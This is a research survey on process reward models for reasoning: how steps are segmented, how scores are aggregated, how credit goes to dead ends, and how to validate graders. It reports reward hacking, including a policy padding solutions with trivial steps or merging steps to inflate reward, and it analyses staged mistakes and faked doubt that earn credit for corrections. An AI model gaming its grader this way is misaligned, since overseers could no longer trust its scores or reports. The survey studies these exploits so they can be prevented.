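In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) taught the policy to mark its own steps. Models often put blank lines around an equation, so splitting the text there separates the equation from its explanation. Under their rules, a step should have one purpose and an unbroken line of thought, and a new step should begin when the work enters a new phase, such as checking the answer. They had a 70-billion-parameter model divide correct solutions by these rules, then trained two smaller policies on the results. The average number of steps fell from 9.6 to 6.0 for one policy and from 9.9 to 6.8 for the other, while their accuracy barely changed.

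The team then used rollouts and an answer key to label steps, and trained judges on the labels. The chunks reduced the number of steps to label from about 5.5 million to 3.5 million. The table shows F1 scores on ProcessBench for judges with 1.5 billion parameters. The ratio labels, like GenPRM's, compare the success rates before and after a step.

| Judge | Labels | Line breaks | Chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
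| Classifier | Hard | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Classifier | Ratio | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Reasons before judging, trained by reinforcement learning | Hard | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Reasons before judging, trained by reinforcement learning | Ratio | 31.0 | 36.2 |

Chunks helped only the judges trained by reinforcement learning. Xiong and colleagues think this kind of training is more sensitive to uninformative steps. ProcessBench comes with its own steps, so all the judges graded the same steps in the test. The best 7-billion-parameter judge scored 61.9, compared with 39.7 for a classifier. Both used chunks, so that gap reflects how the team trained the judge.

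Chunks are also convenient units to replace. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter policy wrote one chunk at a time and rewrote any chunk the judge rejected, up to five times. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 73.3% to 79.0%. The team didn't test models that reason at length, whose solutions have more than 150 steps of about 30 tokens each when split at blank lines. Chunks might help those models more.

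A larger step makes a mistake harder to locate because one verdict covers more text. In the paper's example of a good chunk, the model rewrites x + yi − i + 2 as (x + 2) + yi, losing the −i. A judge that correctly rejects the chunk hasn't identified where in it the mistake occurs.

### The same reasoning with a different score

Choosing among whole solutions usually requires combining the step scores into one number, and with some methods that number depends heavily on how the solution is divided into steps. Suppose a PRM gives every sound step a score of 0.97. The table compares ten-step solutions with the same solutions after each sound step is split in two. The flawed solution has one step that scores 0.40 and is not split. The geometric mean is the *n*-th root of the product of the step scores, where *n* is the number of steps.

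| Rule | Sound, 10 steps | Sound, 20 steps | Flawed, 10 steps | Flawed, 19 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Geometric mean | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Minimum | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Mean | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The product would stay at 0.74 if the PRM gave each half 0.985, since each half carries about half the risk. But there is no particular reason to expect this adjustment from a PRM that scores steps one at a time. Without it, the sound solution scores slightly lower than the flawed ten-step one when cut into 40 steps, and only 0.01 when cut into 150.

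Both means have the opposite problem, because extra sound steps dilute the effect of a bad one. *SeekJudge* (2026), which grades agents that operate computers, averages step scores instead of adding them so that a run doesn't score higher just for being longer, but easy steps can still raise the average. The minimum avoids dilution but doesn't reflect how many steps are bad. With real, noisy scores, it also tends to fall as steps are added, because each one is another chance for a low score.

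How step scores are combined often matters little for picking answers. For three policies, Gadetsky and colleagues found a difference of at most one percentage point between using the product and using the last step's score. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which grades reasoning about images, found the geometric mean best or nearly best, with similar results from some simpler rules. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), the mean did slightly better than the minimum, but the paper adopts the minimum because one error invalidates a proof. The best rule also depends on what the scores mean. Zhang and colleagues recommend the last score for PRMs trained on rollouts, but found that the product and the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on labels from people or a judge.

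These comparisons measure whether the chosen answer is right, but don't test what happens when the same solution is divided into steps differently. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) comes closer by deleting steps from solutions. In all 14 combinations of PRM and benchmark, the deletions changed which solution was selected more often when step scores were combined by product than by geometric mean. The paper cautions that this stability doesn't establish better accuracy. Some changes may be deserved, since the argument may need the deleted step.

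### When the policy controls the cut

Sensitivity to the cut becomes more serious in training, because the policy can learn to exploit it. In ScalePRM, the policy wrote its own step markers. Rahman and colleagues tried the reward

0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

where the verdict is 1 if the PRM accepts the solution and 0 otherwise. A failed solution with four of five steps right earns 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. If the policy adds 16 trivial steps and the mistake remains, 20 of 21 steps are right and the solution earns 0.38.

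The policy learned to do this. After 80 training steps, it solved a problem about number bases in 19 reasoning steps. After 270 training steps, it took 39 to reach the same answer to the same problem. One of the new steps was only a statement that a number was written in base *b*. The reward kept rising during training, but this design had the lowest accuracy of the four the team compared.

A different rule led the policy to merge its steps. The rule gave each step +1 or −1, divided that by the number of steps in the solution, and then subtracted the average over all steps in the group. Each step's credit was the sum of these results from that step to the end of the solution. Suppose a group contains two correct solutions, one with five steps and one with a single step. The five steps get 0.2 each and the single step gets 1, so both solutions total 1. But the average over the six steps is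 0.33, and it is subtracted five times from the longer solution and only once from the shorter one. The longer solution's first step ends up with −0.67, while the single step gets +0.67 (before the rule rescales both). The policy learned to put whole solutions inside one pair of markers. The PRM still treated the contents as several steps, but it usually marked the first part as correct, which was enough to earn the reward.

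Penalties on the number of steps can limit both tricks. Letting the grader decide where to divide the reasoning also helps, although a policy can still add or remove line breaks to influence where a simple program divides it.

### Tying the scores to the outcome

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, keep the product but change what the PRM learns. In their method, conditional reward modelling, the PRM estimates h(t), the probability that step *t* makes the solution go wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. The score of a solution with T steps is then

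S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

and each step's reward is log(1 − h(t)). If the three steps of a solution have error probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.60, the score is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.40, or 0.37, and most of the penalty falls on the third step.

Training pushes the product of the step scores towards 1 for solutions with right answers and towards 0 for the rest. If a process reward model (PRM) gave 0.97 to every step of a correct 20-step solution, the product would be only about 0.54, so training would raise the step scores. This should reduce the bias against long solutions. The PRM is also trained to locate the first error.

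The team used these rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter policy, with no answer key at that stage. The policy averaged 48.5% over six mathematics benchmarks, versus 43.7% when trained on the answer key and 36.9% when trained with an ordinary PRM. Most of the lead over answer-key training comes from three small competition sets, where a few problems can change the score substantially. The PRM itself depended on an answer key, because its training labels came from Math-Shepherd's rollouts. Without the labels for the first error, its accuracy at choosing among 32 solutions fell from 56.6% to 41.6%.

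If the estimates were exact probabilities, how a solution is cut into steps wouldn't affect its score. Merging two steps with a 0.9 and a 0.8 chance of being right would give one step with a 0.72 chance, leaving the product unchanged. But the training doesn't require the PRM's estimates for merged and separate steps to agree.

### Rewards with the same total under any cut

A more general way to remove the incentive to split or merge is to assign a number, called a potential, to each partial solution. The reward for a step is the potential after it minus the potential before it. Like information gains, these rewards always add up to the final potential minus the initial one.

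Suppose the potential starts at 0.40 and goes to 0.60, 0.50 and 0.80. If the chain is divided into three steps, the rewards are +0.20, −0.10 and +0.30. Merging the last two steps gives two rewards of +0.20, and treating the whole chain as one step gives a single reward of +0.40. The total is +0.40 in each case. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding rewards of this form to an existing reward doesn't change which policies are best. Zhang and colleagues derive their step rewards from this result, with log S(t) as the potential.

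The guarantee covers only the total. In the merged version, the drop of 0.10 disappears, so a reader can't see that the model made a mistake and then repaired it. Further processing can also make the totals differ. If a developer discards negative rewards, the three-step version totals 0.50 and the single step still totals 0.40.

The potential must also depend only on the text. A PRM that multiplies one estimate per step may assign a different potential to the same text when it is divided into steps differently. If the potential measures the chance of success, the false rule about floating fish still receives a large reward, however the chain is divided.

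### Easy-to-check steps that didn't help

In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) warn against expecting too much from dividing reasoning into well-sized steps. They built puzzles with steps that are unusually easy to check. In one type, the model works out the price of a dish from a series of comparisons, such as two burritos costing 12 dollars less than two crab cakes, and must derive one price per step. In half the puzzles a comparison is missing, so the right answer is "Unknown". The other type uses chains of logical implications.

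The team split the reasoning into steps at sentence boundaries, line breaks and explicit markers. They took rewards from a language-model judge, rules that matched intermediate values, and entropy, and combined them with outcome rewards in several ways. None of these designs worked for any of three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, on either type of puzzle. Even rewards that seemed plausible suited only one of the two types.

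Liu and colleagues give no figures for these attempts, and the models may have been too weak to write many good steps for a reward to reinforce. Outcome rewards alone also failed on the price puzzles, where all three models learned to answer "Unknown" every time. Adding a correct worked solution to each group of samples raised one model's accuracy from 50% to 99%. The failure suggests that clear boundaries and checkable values aren't enough, but it doesn't show that the way reasoning is divided into steps is unimportant.

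### The smallest unit that can be judged

For grading validity, it is sensible to make each step the smallest unit whose support can be judged in context. Smaller steps make mistakes easier to locate. A step must contain enough for a judge to say what supports it, but it needn't repeat the earlier steps or the sources, which the judge can read. In the hall example, the first two lines form one step and the last line forms another. A long chunk of algebra with a single purpose would become several steps.

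This rule doesn't prevent padding, because a judge can easily confirm a trivial statement. The reward therefore shouldn't increase with the number of steps or the share that pass. The step size the rule allows also depends on the judge, since an expert may be able to assess an inference that a weaker judge needs broken into smaller steps.

An analogy is a useful test of the rule. Suppose a model argues, "The next town's library opened on Sundays and visits rose. Both towns have a Sunday market, so visits would rise here too." A grader can check separately that visits rose and that both towns have a market. Whether the markets make the towns comparable depends on the conclusion, because a market brings people into the centre, which matters for visits but not for the cost of staff. The comparison and the conclusion therefore belong in one step. A separate step saying "the towns are similar"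 would be too vague to judge. The rule settles where the step begins and ends, but the grader must still decide which other analogies to compare this one with, which is the generality problem.

A literature synthesis is harder to check in small steps. Suppose a model reviews nine studies of Sunday opening. Six found more visits, and three found no change in towns where the shops were closed on Sundays. The model concludes that Sunday opening raises visits only where shops are open. A grader can check each study's result against one paper, but the conclusion depends on all nine, even though it is also a single sentence. For example, the three studies might also be the only ones conducted in winter, which could explain their results instead, and a grader would have to compare all nine to notice this.

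Splitting the conclusion into "six studies agree" and "the other three differ because the shops were closed" doesn't remove the difficulty, because the second part still requires the comparison. A short step can therefore take days to judge. A grader that can read only the abstracts should leave the conclusion unscored, since a score would mostly reflect how plausible the sentence sounds.

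## Credit for dead ends and backtracking

Many schemes for labelling steps stop at the first error. PRM800K's labellers mostly did, and a grader taking ProcessBench only has to find the first faulty step. For that benchmark, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports the first step that its process reward model scores below 0.5, so later steps can't change the verdict. If a model makes a mistake in step 4 and corrects it in step 6, the correction gets no grade. This mattered little when models rarely noticed their own mistakes, but reasoning models now try ideas, drop them and backtrack many times in one solution.

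### Steps after the first error

*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tests PRMs on two sets of solutions that all end in the right answer. In one set every step is correct, and in the other the model makes a mistake and then repairs it. A PRM from the Math-Shepherd project accepted 79% of the first set but only 27% of the second. For two newer PRMs, acceptance dropped from 93% to 59% and from 98% to 88%. Rejecting a repaired solution is correct if the PRM is meant to flag any false step, but someone who uses that PRM to choose an answer will lose good solutions.

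In the team's own labels, a step after a mistake counts as incorrect if it builds on the mistake, and as correct if it repairs the mistake or starts a sound new approach. OpenAI's o1 applied these rules, and human checkers agreed with 96% of its labels, compared with 67% for GPT-4o. The resulting PRM chose a right answer from 64 candidates for 81.6% of the problems in MATH-500, while the best of the other PRMs reached 77.8%.

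The extra labels explain only part of that lead. In a comparison using the same solutions, accuracy was 78.0% when the labels stopped at the first error and 79.2% with all the labels. Adding more truncated solutions to equalize the number of labels also gave 79.2%. So on these problems, labelling the later steps mainly reduces the number of solutions needed. On 30 harder competition problems, the full labels did better, but only by two problems.

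### Supposing and asserting

Under these rules, every abandoned idea still counts as a mistake. In the lake investigation, a model might write "A pesticide killed the fish" and later withdraw it. Or it might write "Suppose a pesticide killed the fish. Then their gills should contain residue." The second version claims only that a pesticide would leave residue, which is true in this example. When the laboratory finds none, the model drops the supposition without having to correct anything.

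The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called reasoning that proposes a hypothesis "abduction". In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), he argued that abduction "commits us to nothing" and only puts a hypothesis on the list of cases to try. But a hypothesis can still be bad. In *On the Justification of Abduction*, Peirce held that a hypothesis ends in a question, and that idle questions do harm too.

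A grader that confuses a supposition with a mistake will penalize careful work. The labelling prompt in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) covers the steps between a mistake and the point where the model detects it. Steps that examine the mistake count as reflection, while steps that continue from it without a new approach count as incorrect. This is sensible after a real mistake. But a judge that took "Suppose a pesticide killed the fish" for a mistake would also reject the step that tests the idea by working out what a pesticide would do to the gills.

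To tell whether a model is asserting a claim or only supposing it, the grader has to follow the claim through the chain. The wording alone is unreliable, because a model could learn to write "suppose" before every doubtful claim. If a later conclusion depends on the claim and the model didn't test it first, the model has in effect asserted it.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) outlines a way to do this by treating reasoning as a graph of claims that the model can add, revise or delete. The graph contains an error if any claim in it is false or doesn't follow from the claims it rests on. Once the model deletes a mistaken claim and everything that depended on it, the mistake no longer counts. This suits a reader who relies only on the claims left at the end, but it gives no credit for the work of ruling out a wrong idea.

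### What a refuted idea is worth

That work can reduce uncertainty substantially. Suppose that, before any tests, the evidence supports a probability of 0.5 that a pesticide was the cause, 0.3 that it was low oxygen and 0.2 that it was disease. A laboratory test that would settle whether it was a pesticide finds no residue, so the probability of low oxygen rises to 0.6 and that of disease to 0.4. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, falls from 1.485 to 0.971 bits, a drop of about 0.51.

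Before the result came in, there was an even chance that the test would find residue and end the investigation, which would have gained the full 1.49 bits. The expected gain was therefore

0.5 × 1.49 + 0.5 × 0.51 = 1.00 bit

The table gives the same figures for equally decisive tests of the other two candidates.

| Candidate tested | Expected gain | Gain if confirmed | Gain if refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
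| Pesticide (0.5) | 1.00 | 1.49 | 0.51 |
| Low oxygen (0.3) | 0.88 | 1.49 | 0.62 |
| Disease (0.2) | 0.72 | 1.49 | 0.53 |

Testing for a pesticide was the best choice, but because low oxygen was the real cause, testing for disease would have gained slightly more. The realised gain combines the quality of the choice (1.00) with luck (−0.49). If the probabilities are accurate, luck averages to zero over many cases, so rewarding realised gains is a noisier way of rewarding good choices.

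Realised gain can also be negative, as it was when the model corrected its misreading of the laboratory report. If the pesticide had started with a probability of 0.8 and the other two with 0.1 each, ruling it out would raise entropy from 0.92 to 1 bit. Expected gain is never negative, and for that test it would still be 0.72 bits.

### The cost of a test

A good choice also depends on what the test costs. Peirce (1901), in *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses*, observed that disproving a single hypothesis can take several able people their whole working lives. In the 1903 lecture he advised trying a hypothesis that takes two or three days to test before one that takes a month, even if it seems a good deal less likely. A grader can build this into the score:

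credit = expected gain − price × cost

Suppose the residue test takes ten days and an oxygen reading takes one. If we subtract 0.05 bits for each day of waiting, the residue test scores 0.50 and the oxygen reading 0.83, so the model should check the oxygen first. If we subtract only 0.01 bits a day, the residue test scores slightly higher, 0.90 to 0.87. Someone has to choose the penalty, and a town where fish are still dying will choose a higher one than a university laboratory. For a language model, the penalty may be for tokens, searches or an expert's time.

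A model can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop. In *Economy of Research*, Peirce argues that each improvement in precision adds less value and requires more resources than the one before, so at some point further investigation is no longer worthwhile.

Measuring a test's value in bits leaves out what people can do with the answer. In Peirce's example from the card game whist, a player with three rounds left doesn't know who holds which cards. Only one arrangement would allow a win, so the player assumes it. Similarly, if an aerator is the only remedy the town can get by tonight, it may be best to test for low oxygen first, even if its probability is 0.1.

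### Four ways to reward a dead end

A developer can penalise abandoned ideas, ignore them, reward them for the progress they actually lead to, or reward them for the information they could be expected to provide. The table shows the result of applying each rule to the residue test.

| Rule | Credit for the test | Behaviour it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise | Negative | Committing to the first idea, or hiding failed ones |
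| Ignore | 0 | Exploring with no concern for waste |
| Realised progress | 0.51 bits | Testing ideas that look likely to pay off, and staging recoveries if setbacks cost too little |
| Expected information | 1.00 bit, minus the cost | Choosing informative tests, and exaggerating doubt |

Penalties push a policy towards sentences that can't be wrong. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), each sentence earned +1 if it was faithful to the supplied text and −1 if it wasn't. The model learned to write sentences that were correct but added nothing, so the paper added a penalty for sentences with no information gain. A policy that loses points for every refuted candidate has a similar incentive to avoid risky candidates. It may also keep testing candidates internally and write down only the one that survives, which leaves the grader with less to check.

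Ignoring dead ends is hard to exploit, and ordinary outcome rewards come close to it, since they treat useful and pointless detours alike.

Rewarding realised progress can encourage staged mistakes, as can rewarding only positive information gains. If the penalty for a setback is smaller than the reward for recovering from it, a policy gains reward by misreporting a laboratory result and then correcting it. Li and colleagues remove this incentive by rewarding progress only when it exceeds its previous high.

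The risk is greater when the recovery has its own reward. In *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026), an agent that returns to an earlier point earns the value of the new branch minus the value of the abandoned one. If those values are 0.6 and 0.1, the agent earns 0.5 for returning, while an agent that reached 0.6 directly doesn't get this reward. The earlier steps keep their usual reward, so whether an agent gains by failing first depends on how much reward it loses on the bad branch.

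*OPERA* (2026) applies a related idea to open-ended tasks with a reference answer. A reflection counts as productive if it contains one of a list of reflective words and makes the reference answer more likely. The size of the increase doesn't matter, which keeps small fluctuations in probability from distorting the reward. The method adjusts the total reward to discourage long, redundant reasoning. A deliberate mistake followed by a correction would still count as a productive reflection.

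Scoring steps by expected information gives staged mistakes very little credit, provided that the grader supplies the probabilities. If the case file makes a claim 98% certain, even a decisive check of it earns only 0.14 bits. But if the grader accepts the model's own probabilities, the model can report even odds on two answers when it can already identify the right one, and earn a full bit for deciding. This scoring rule also gives credit for choosing a good test even if the model then ignores the result.

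### What happens when models abandon ideas

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), Feng, Kempe and colleagues measured how dead ends relate to accuracy in ten reasoning models. They used a language model to convert each reasoning chain into a graph and mark the steps in abandoned branches. The failed-step fraction is the share of steps marked this way. Because "failed" here means abandoned, the fraction includes sound tests of wrong ideas and omits false steps that the model never withdrew.

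In every model, on both mathematics and science questions, chains with a lower failed-step fraction were more often right. The team compared 16 chains for each question, so the pattern can't be explained just by hard questions causing both dead ends and wrong answers. The fraction predicted accuracy more consistently than the length of the chain or the share of it spent reviewing earlier work. Choosing the chain with the lowest fraction out of 64 raised accuracy on a 2025 competition by roughly 5 to 13% compared with choosing at random.

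This selection result would also appear if a model needs fewer attempts on problems it understands, though Feng and colleagues treat it as causal evidence. Their second experiment tests the cause more directly. They took chains with wrong answers, cut them off after a failed branch, and had the model continue eight times, with the branch kept, deleted, and replaced by a short summary. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

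| Model and branch | Branch kept | Summary | Branch deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT oss 120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT oss 120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

Deleting the branch helped every time, which suggests that ideas models have dropped still influence them. The size of the effect is less certain because all the chains had gone wrong. Their text was unusually likely to be misleading, so deleting any long piece of it might have helped. None of the three versions tests this by removing an equal amount of other text.

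The finding is a reason to delete failed branches once they have served their purpose, but a weak reason to penalise the attempt. In a competition problem, the solver often learns little from an abandoned method about which method will work. The lake investigation has only three candidates, so ruling one out narrows the search. A model that deleted the residue test might suspect a pesticide again, so it should keep at least a summary of the test.

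Much of what looks like backtracking doesn't change the model's answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) separated the reasoning up to a model's first candidate answer from the reasoning after it, and found that the later part mostly confirmed that answer. Training on examples with more reflection improved accuracy, but mainly by making the first answer better. Rewarding reflective language would therefore mostly reward models for confirming answers they had already reached.

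Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, reward progress over whole attempts instead. They divide a model's reasoning into these attempts, which they call episodes, for example where it writes "wait" or "alternatively". After an episode, they make the model stop and answer, and estimate how often it is right. The reward is the change in that accuracy over the episode, like a step's advantage but for a whole episode.

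A false step inside an episode carries no penalty if the episode as a whole helps. In the lake example, if the model guesses in proportion to the probabilities, ruling out a pesticide raises its chance of answering "low oxygen" from 0.3 to 0.6, so the dead end receives a credit of +0.30.

Qu and colleagues first showed that a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model often makes no such progress. In chains with more than 40 episodes, its accuracy didn't rise steadily and sometimes fell. Stopping the model early and taking a majority vote over several quick answers often worked better than letting it continue.

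They then added the progress reward to the outcome reward when training two 1.5-billion-parameter models. Over five mathematics benchmarks, one model's average rose from 54.5% to 55.9%, compared with 55.0% with outcome rewards alone. The other rose from 44.9% to 47.1%, compared with 46.0%. The team correctly describes these gains as two to three times those from outcome rewards alone, but the difference is only about one percentage point. Efficiency improved more, with about 1.5 times the accuracy per token of outcome rewards. A plain length penalty, which penalized every detour at the same rate, cut the first model's average to 50.8%. The method still needs an answer key to measure accuracy after each episode.

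### Norms of belief and norms of inquiry

None of these studies rewards expected information, so the argument for it rests on theory. Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, explains why standards for belief aren't enough to judge the steps of an inquiry. ("Zetetic" means related to inquiry.) She imagines spending an hour outside Grand Central Station in New York, counting the windows of the Chrysler Building. The usual norms of belief permit her to learn countless other things about the street during that hour, since she has excellent evidence for them. But anyone who wants to answer a question ought to take the steps needed to answer it, and to finish her count she has to ignore most of that evidence.

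Friedman thinks this conflict is a problem for epistemology. Others disagree about how serious it is. *Inquiry and the epistemic* holds that the two kinds of norm answer different questions. Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, argues that norms of inquiry are practical rather than distinctively epistemic. Haziza, in *Reconciling the Epistemic and the Zetetic*, argues that the two kinds of norm can be reconciled.

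A developer doesn't have to settle this dispute. On any of these views, a true and well-supported sentence can waste an investigator's time, so a grade for validity doesn't show whether the model chose a good line of investigation. Peirce similarly wrote that a hypothesis can be justified and still not be advantageous to pursue. A grader should score validity and the choice of investigation separately. If it adds the two scores together, a policy can offset pointless tests with true remarks, or false claims with clever tests.

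### Checking a dead end without the answer

A grader who doesn't know what killed the fish can still check whether an idea was worth testing. The grader needs a list of the serious candidates, a rough probability for each, and the cost of the available tests. The probabilities are the weakest part, since competent judges may disagree about them. Peirce thought relying heavily on such likelihoods was a grave mistake, except in extreme cases, because they are mostly subjective. Judges can agree more easily on costs and predictions, so the grader should give low marks only for clear failures, such as an expensive test of an idea that the case file already rules out.

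It can also check whether the test was sound. *Strong Inference*, a well-known account of scientific method, recommends experiments whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one hypothesis. Checking whether the dead fish float doesn't meet this standard, because they may float whatever killed them. A test can be informative without being decisive. Suppose the pesticide breaks down quickly, so the laboratory would detect it only 60% of the time if it were the cause. The expected gain then falls from 1.00 to 0.40 bits, and after a clean result the probability that the pesticide was the cause is still 0.2 / 0.7, or 29%.

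That number matters for the last check, which is whether the model dropped the idea when the evidence required it. A model that still blames the pesticide after a decisive test has made an error, even if it later reaches the right answer by accident. If the test was the weaker one, a model that rules the pesticide out has given up too early. The grader can judge both cases from the text and the properties of the test.

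In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply similar checks to writing, which has no answer key. Reasoning before answering had raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 24.6% to 73.9%, but its writing score only from 78.2 to 79.1, and the team found that models rarely check or revise their ideas when they write. They trained a model to do so. A judge checks whether each reflection found a real problem, whether the proposed revision fitted the grading criteria, and whether the final text made that revision. A reflection scores +1 if it passes all three checks and −1 otherwise. The average of these scores counts only if the judge finds the finished text at least as good as a reference.

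Rewarding the reflections as well as the finished text, rather than the text alone, raised the writing score from 82.2 to 83.8 and shortened the reasoning by 20%. Results on a translation test barely changed. The quality of the reflections rose from 0.66 to 0.81, but some increase was almost certain because the reward used the same criteria.

The three checks don't rule out a staged mistake. While drafting the landlord letter, a model could deliberately leave out the date the leak began, then point out the omission and add the date. This passes all three checks because the problem is real, the revision is right and the final letter contains it. Since the reward is an average, one such repair is enough for the maximum. To catch this, the judge would also have to check whether the model had any reason to write the first version, but a single omitted date looks the same whether the model forgot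 it or left it out on purpose. A pattern across many letters would be easier to detect, for example if the model omitted the date only in drafts it was about to revise.

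## Testing a step grader without an answer key

The judge that checks revisions to the landlord letter may be wrong, and there is no answer key to show how often. A developer can test it in several ways, but each test misses faults that another would find.

### Hiding a key that exists

Researchers usually build the grader in a domain that has answers, but don't use those answers until the end, when they compare the grader's verdicts with trusted labels. Rahman and colleagues did this with ScalePRM, and Gadetsky and colleagues with their unsupervised PRM. Both used ProcessBench's human labels only for the final measurement. The labels need to cover individual steps, because a PRM can be good at choosing right answers but bad at locating errors. This design shows that a method can work without an answer key, but tasks that have no key may also differ from mathematics in other ways.

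Even within mathematics, a grader that does well on one benchmark can do much worse on another. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent competition problems, most of them open-ended. Human experts labelled all 1,860 steps, using the official solutions as a reference. The 72-billion-parameter PRM that scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3 at finding the first error in these solutions, and a general Llama model fell from 58.0 to 2.5. The weakest graders accepted nearly every step. The problems were harder, the solutions came from stronger models, and the experts marked a true statement wrong if the solution didn't justify it, so it is unclear which change lowered the scores most.

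Pandit and colleagues also tried voting, which had helped ScalePRM. They had a 20-billion-parameter model quickly review each step up to 16 times and took the majority verdict, but this made almost no difference. Letting the same model reason for longer raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9. The two voting results don't directly conflict, because ScalePRM used its votes to train a new grader, but voting may not help on harder, open-ended problems.

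In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted errors in chains of medical reasoning. The best mathematics PRM they tested found only 31.7% of the faulty steps. Transfer from medicine to mathematics varied by model. A PRM they trained on medical data scored 55.3 on ProcessBench, above six of nine PRMs trained on mathematics. A Llama model trained on the same data did slightly better than that PRM on the medical test but scored only 25.2 on ProcessBench. A good score in one subject is therefore weak evidence of a good score in another, and these medical questions still had known answers.

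### Comparing the grader with experts

Experts can label steps even where nobody knows the outcome. To check ScalePRM's labels, Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps from 75 solutions themselves, without seeing the judge's labels. They agreed with the step-by-step votes on 89% of steps and with single reviews on 76%. This supports voting on steps, at least in mathematics, though labels from outsiders would be stronger evidence.

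To interpret a figure like 89%, it helps to know how often two experts agree with each other. If each is right with probability *p* about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, then

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

In MedPRMBench, two physicians agreed on 84.7% of 5,763 steps, which makes *p* about 0.92. Even a perfect grader would then match each physician on only about 92% of steps.

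Experts can disagree more about open-ended work. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), which involved a task similar to grading a literature review, two experts agreed on 69% of judgements about factual precision and 83% about recall. Discussing their disagreements after the first round raised agreement on precision from 64% to 72%. According to the paper, experts may also disagree for legitimate reasons, such as different priorities.

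Annotators may agree more when the questions are narrower. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), annotators judged whether a passage supported a statement and whether a statement was factual. Their agreement was 0.76 on support and 0.51 on factuality, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Narrow questions aren't always enough. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five experts checked medical claims against the same abstracts, and their agreement stayed low after several rounds of improvements to the task.

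Raw agreement can also be misleading if nearly every step gets the same label. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three annotators judge whether a model's analysis of a human rights case contained each required step. They agreed 97% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.14, where

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If annotators answered "yes" at random 98% of the time, two of them would agree on 0.98² + 0.02², or 96%, of the steps. The paper reasonably attributes the low kappa to this imbalance. But the 97% agreement doesn't show that the annotators could recognize a missing step, because there were hardly any. A test set needs plenty of bad steps to show whether annotators can recognize them.

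*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) contains 951 critiques of philosophical arguments. Experts rated whether each critique's claims were correct, and separately rated how strong the critique was and how central a point it attacked. A developer can therefore check whether a grader meant to measure correctness is scoring strength or centrality instead.

### Planting errors

A developer who inserts a mistake into a sound argument knows where it is, even if nobody knows whether the conclusion is true. But realistic mistakes are hard to make. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the models found the first set too easily. Making good errors required deleting text as well as changing it. *FLAWS* (2025) uses a language model to identify a paper's key claims and introduce errors that undermine them.

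A single detection rate can hide large differences between types of error. The PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on their own medical data found 97.5% of the steps with an altered number, but only 68.8% of those with a missing safety check and 53.4% of those with a missing prerequisite. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best automatic reviewer mentioned the planted error in only 27% of 115 scientific papers. It had recorded some of the other errors in its log but left them out of the final review, so a grader's score can depend on whether the developer checks its log or only its final output.

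The test must also include the unaltered text. In MedPRMBench, QwQ-32B flagged 85.7% of the faulty steps but also 84.1% of the sound steps in the same chains, so it barely distinguished the two. Even a careful test with planted errors covers only the kinds of mistake its designers thought to plant, and Pandit and colleagues warn that these may not resemble the mistakes models naturally make.

### Rephrasing the argument

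A step grader should give an argument the same score when its wording changes but its logic doesn't. Checking this requires no answer key, only someone to confirm that the meaning is unchanged. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) rephrased solutions from ProcessBench and scored them with two 7-billion-parameter PRMs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average scores fell by only 0.01 and 0.02. Inserting an unfounded assumption, which does change the logic, lowered one PRM's scores by 0.78 on average but the other's by only 0.15.

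Rephrasing had a much larger effect after a policy had trained on a PRM's scores. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on competition problems, with a PRM of the same size as its only source of reward. On new problems, the average score rose from 0.246 to 0.641. When the team rephrased the trained policy's solutions, it fell to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was

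(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 43%

So 43% of the gain depended on wording. The team attributes the rest to content, but accuracy on the training problems stayed below 4%, so this doesn't show that the reasoning improved. This PRM was smaller than the two in the earlier test, which may explain part of the difference. Training had also favoured wording that the PRM scored highly, while ordinary solutions contain such wording only by chance.

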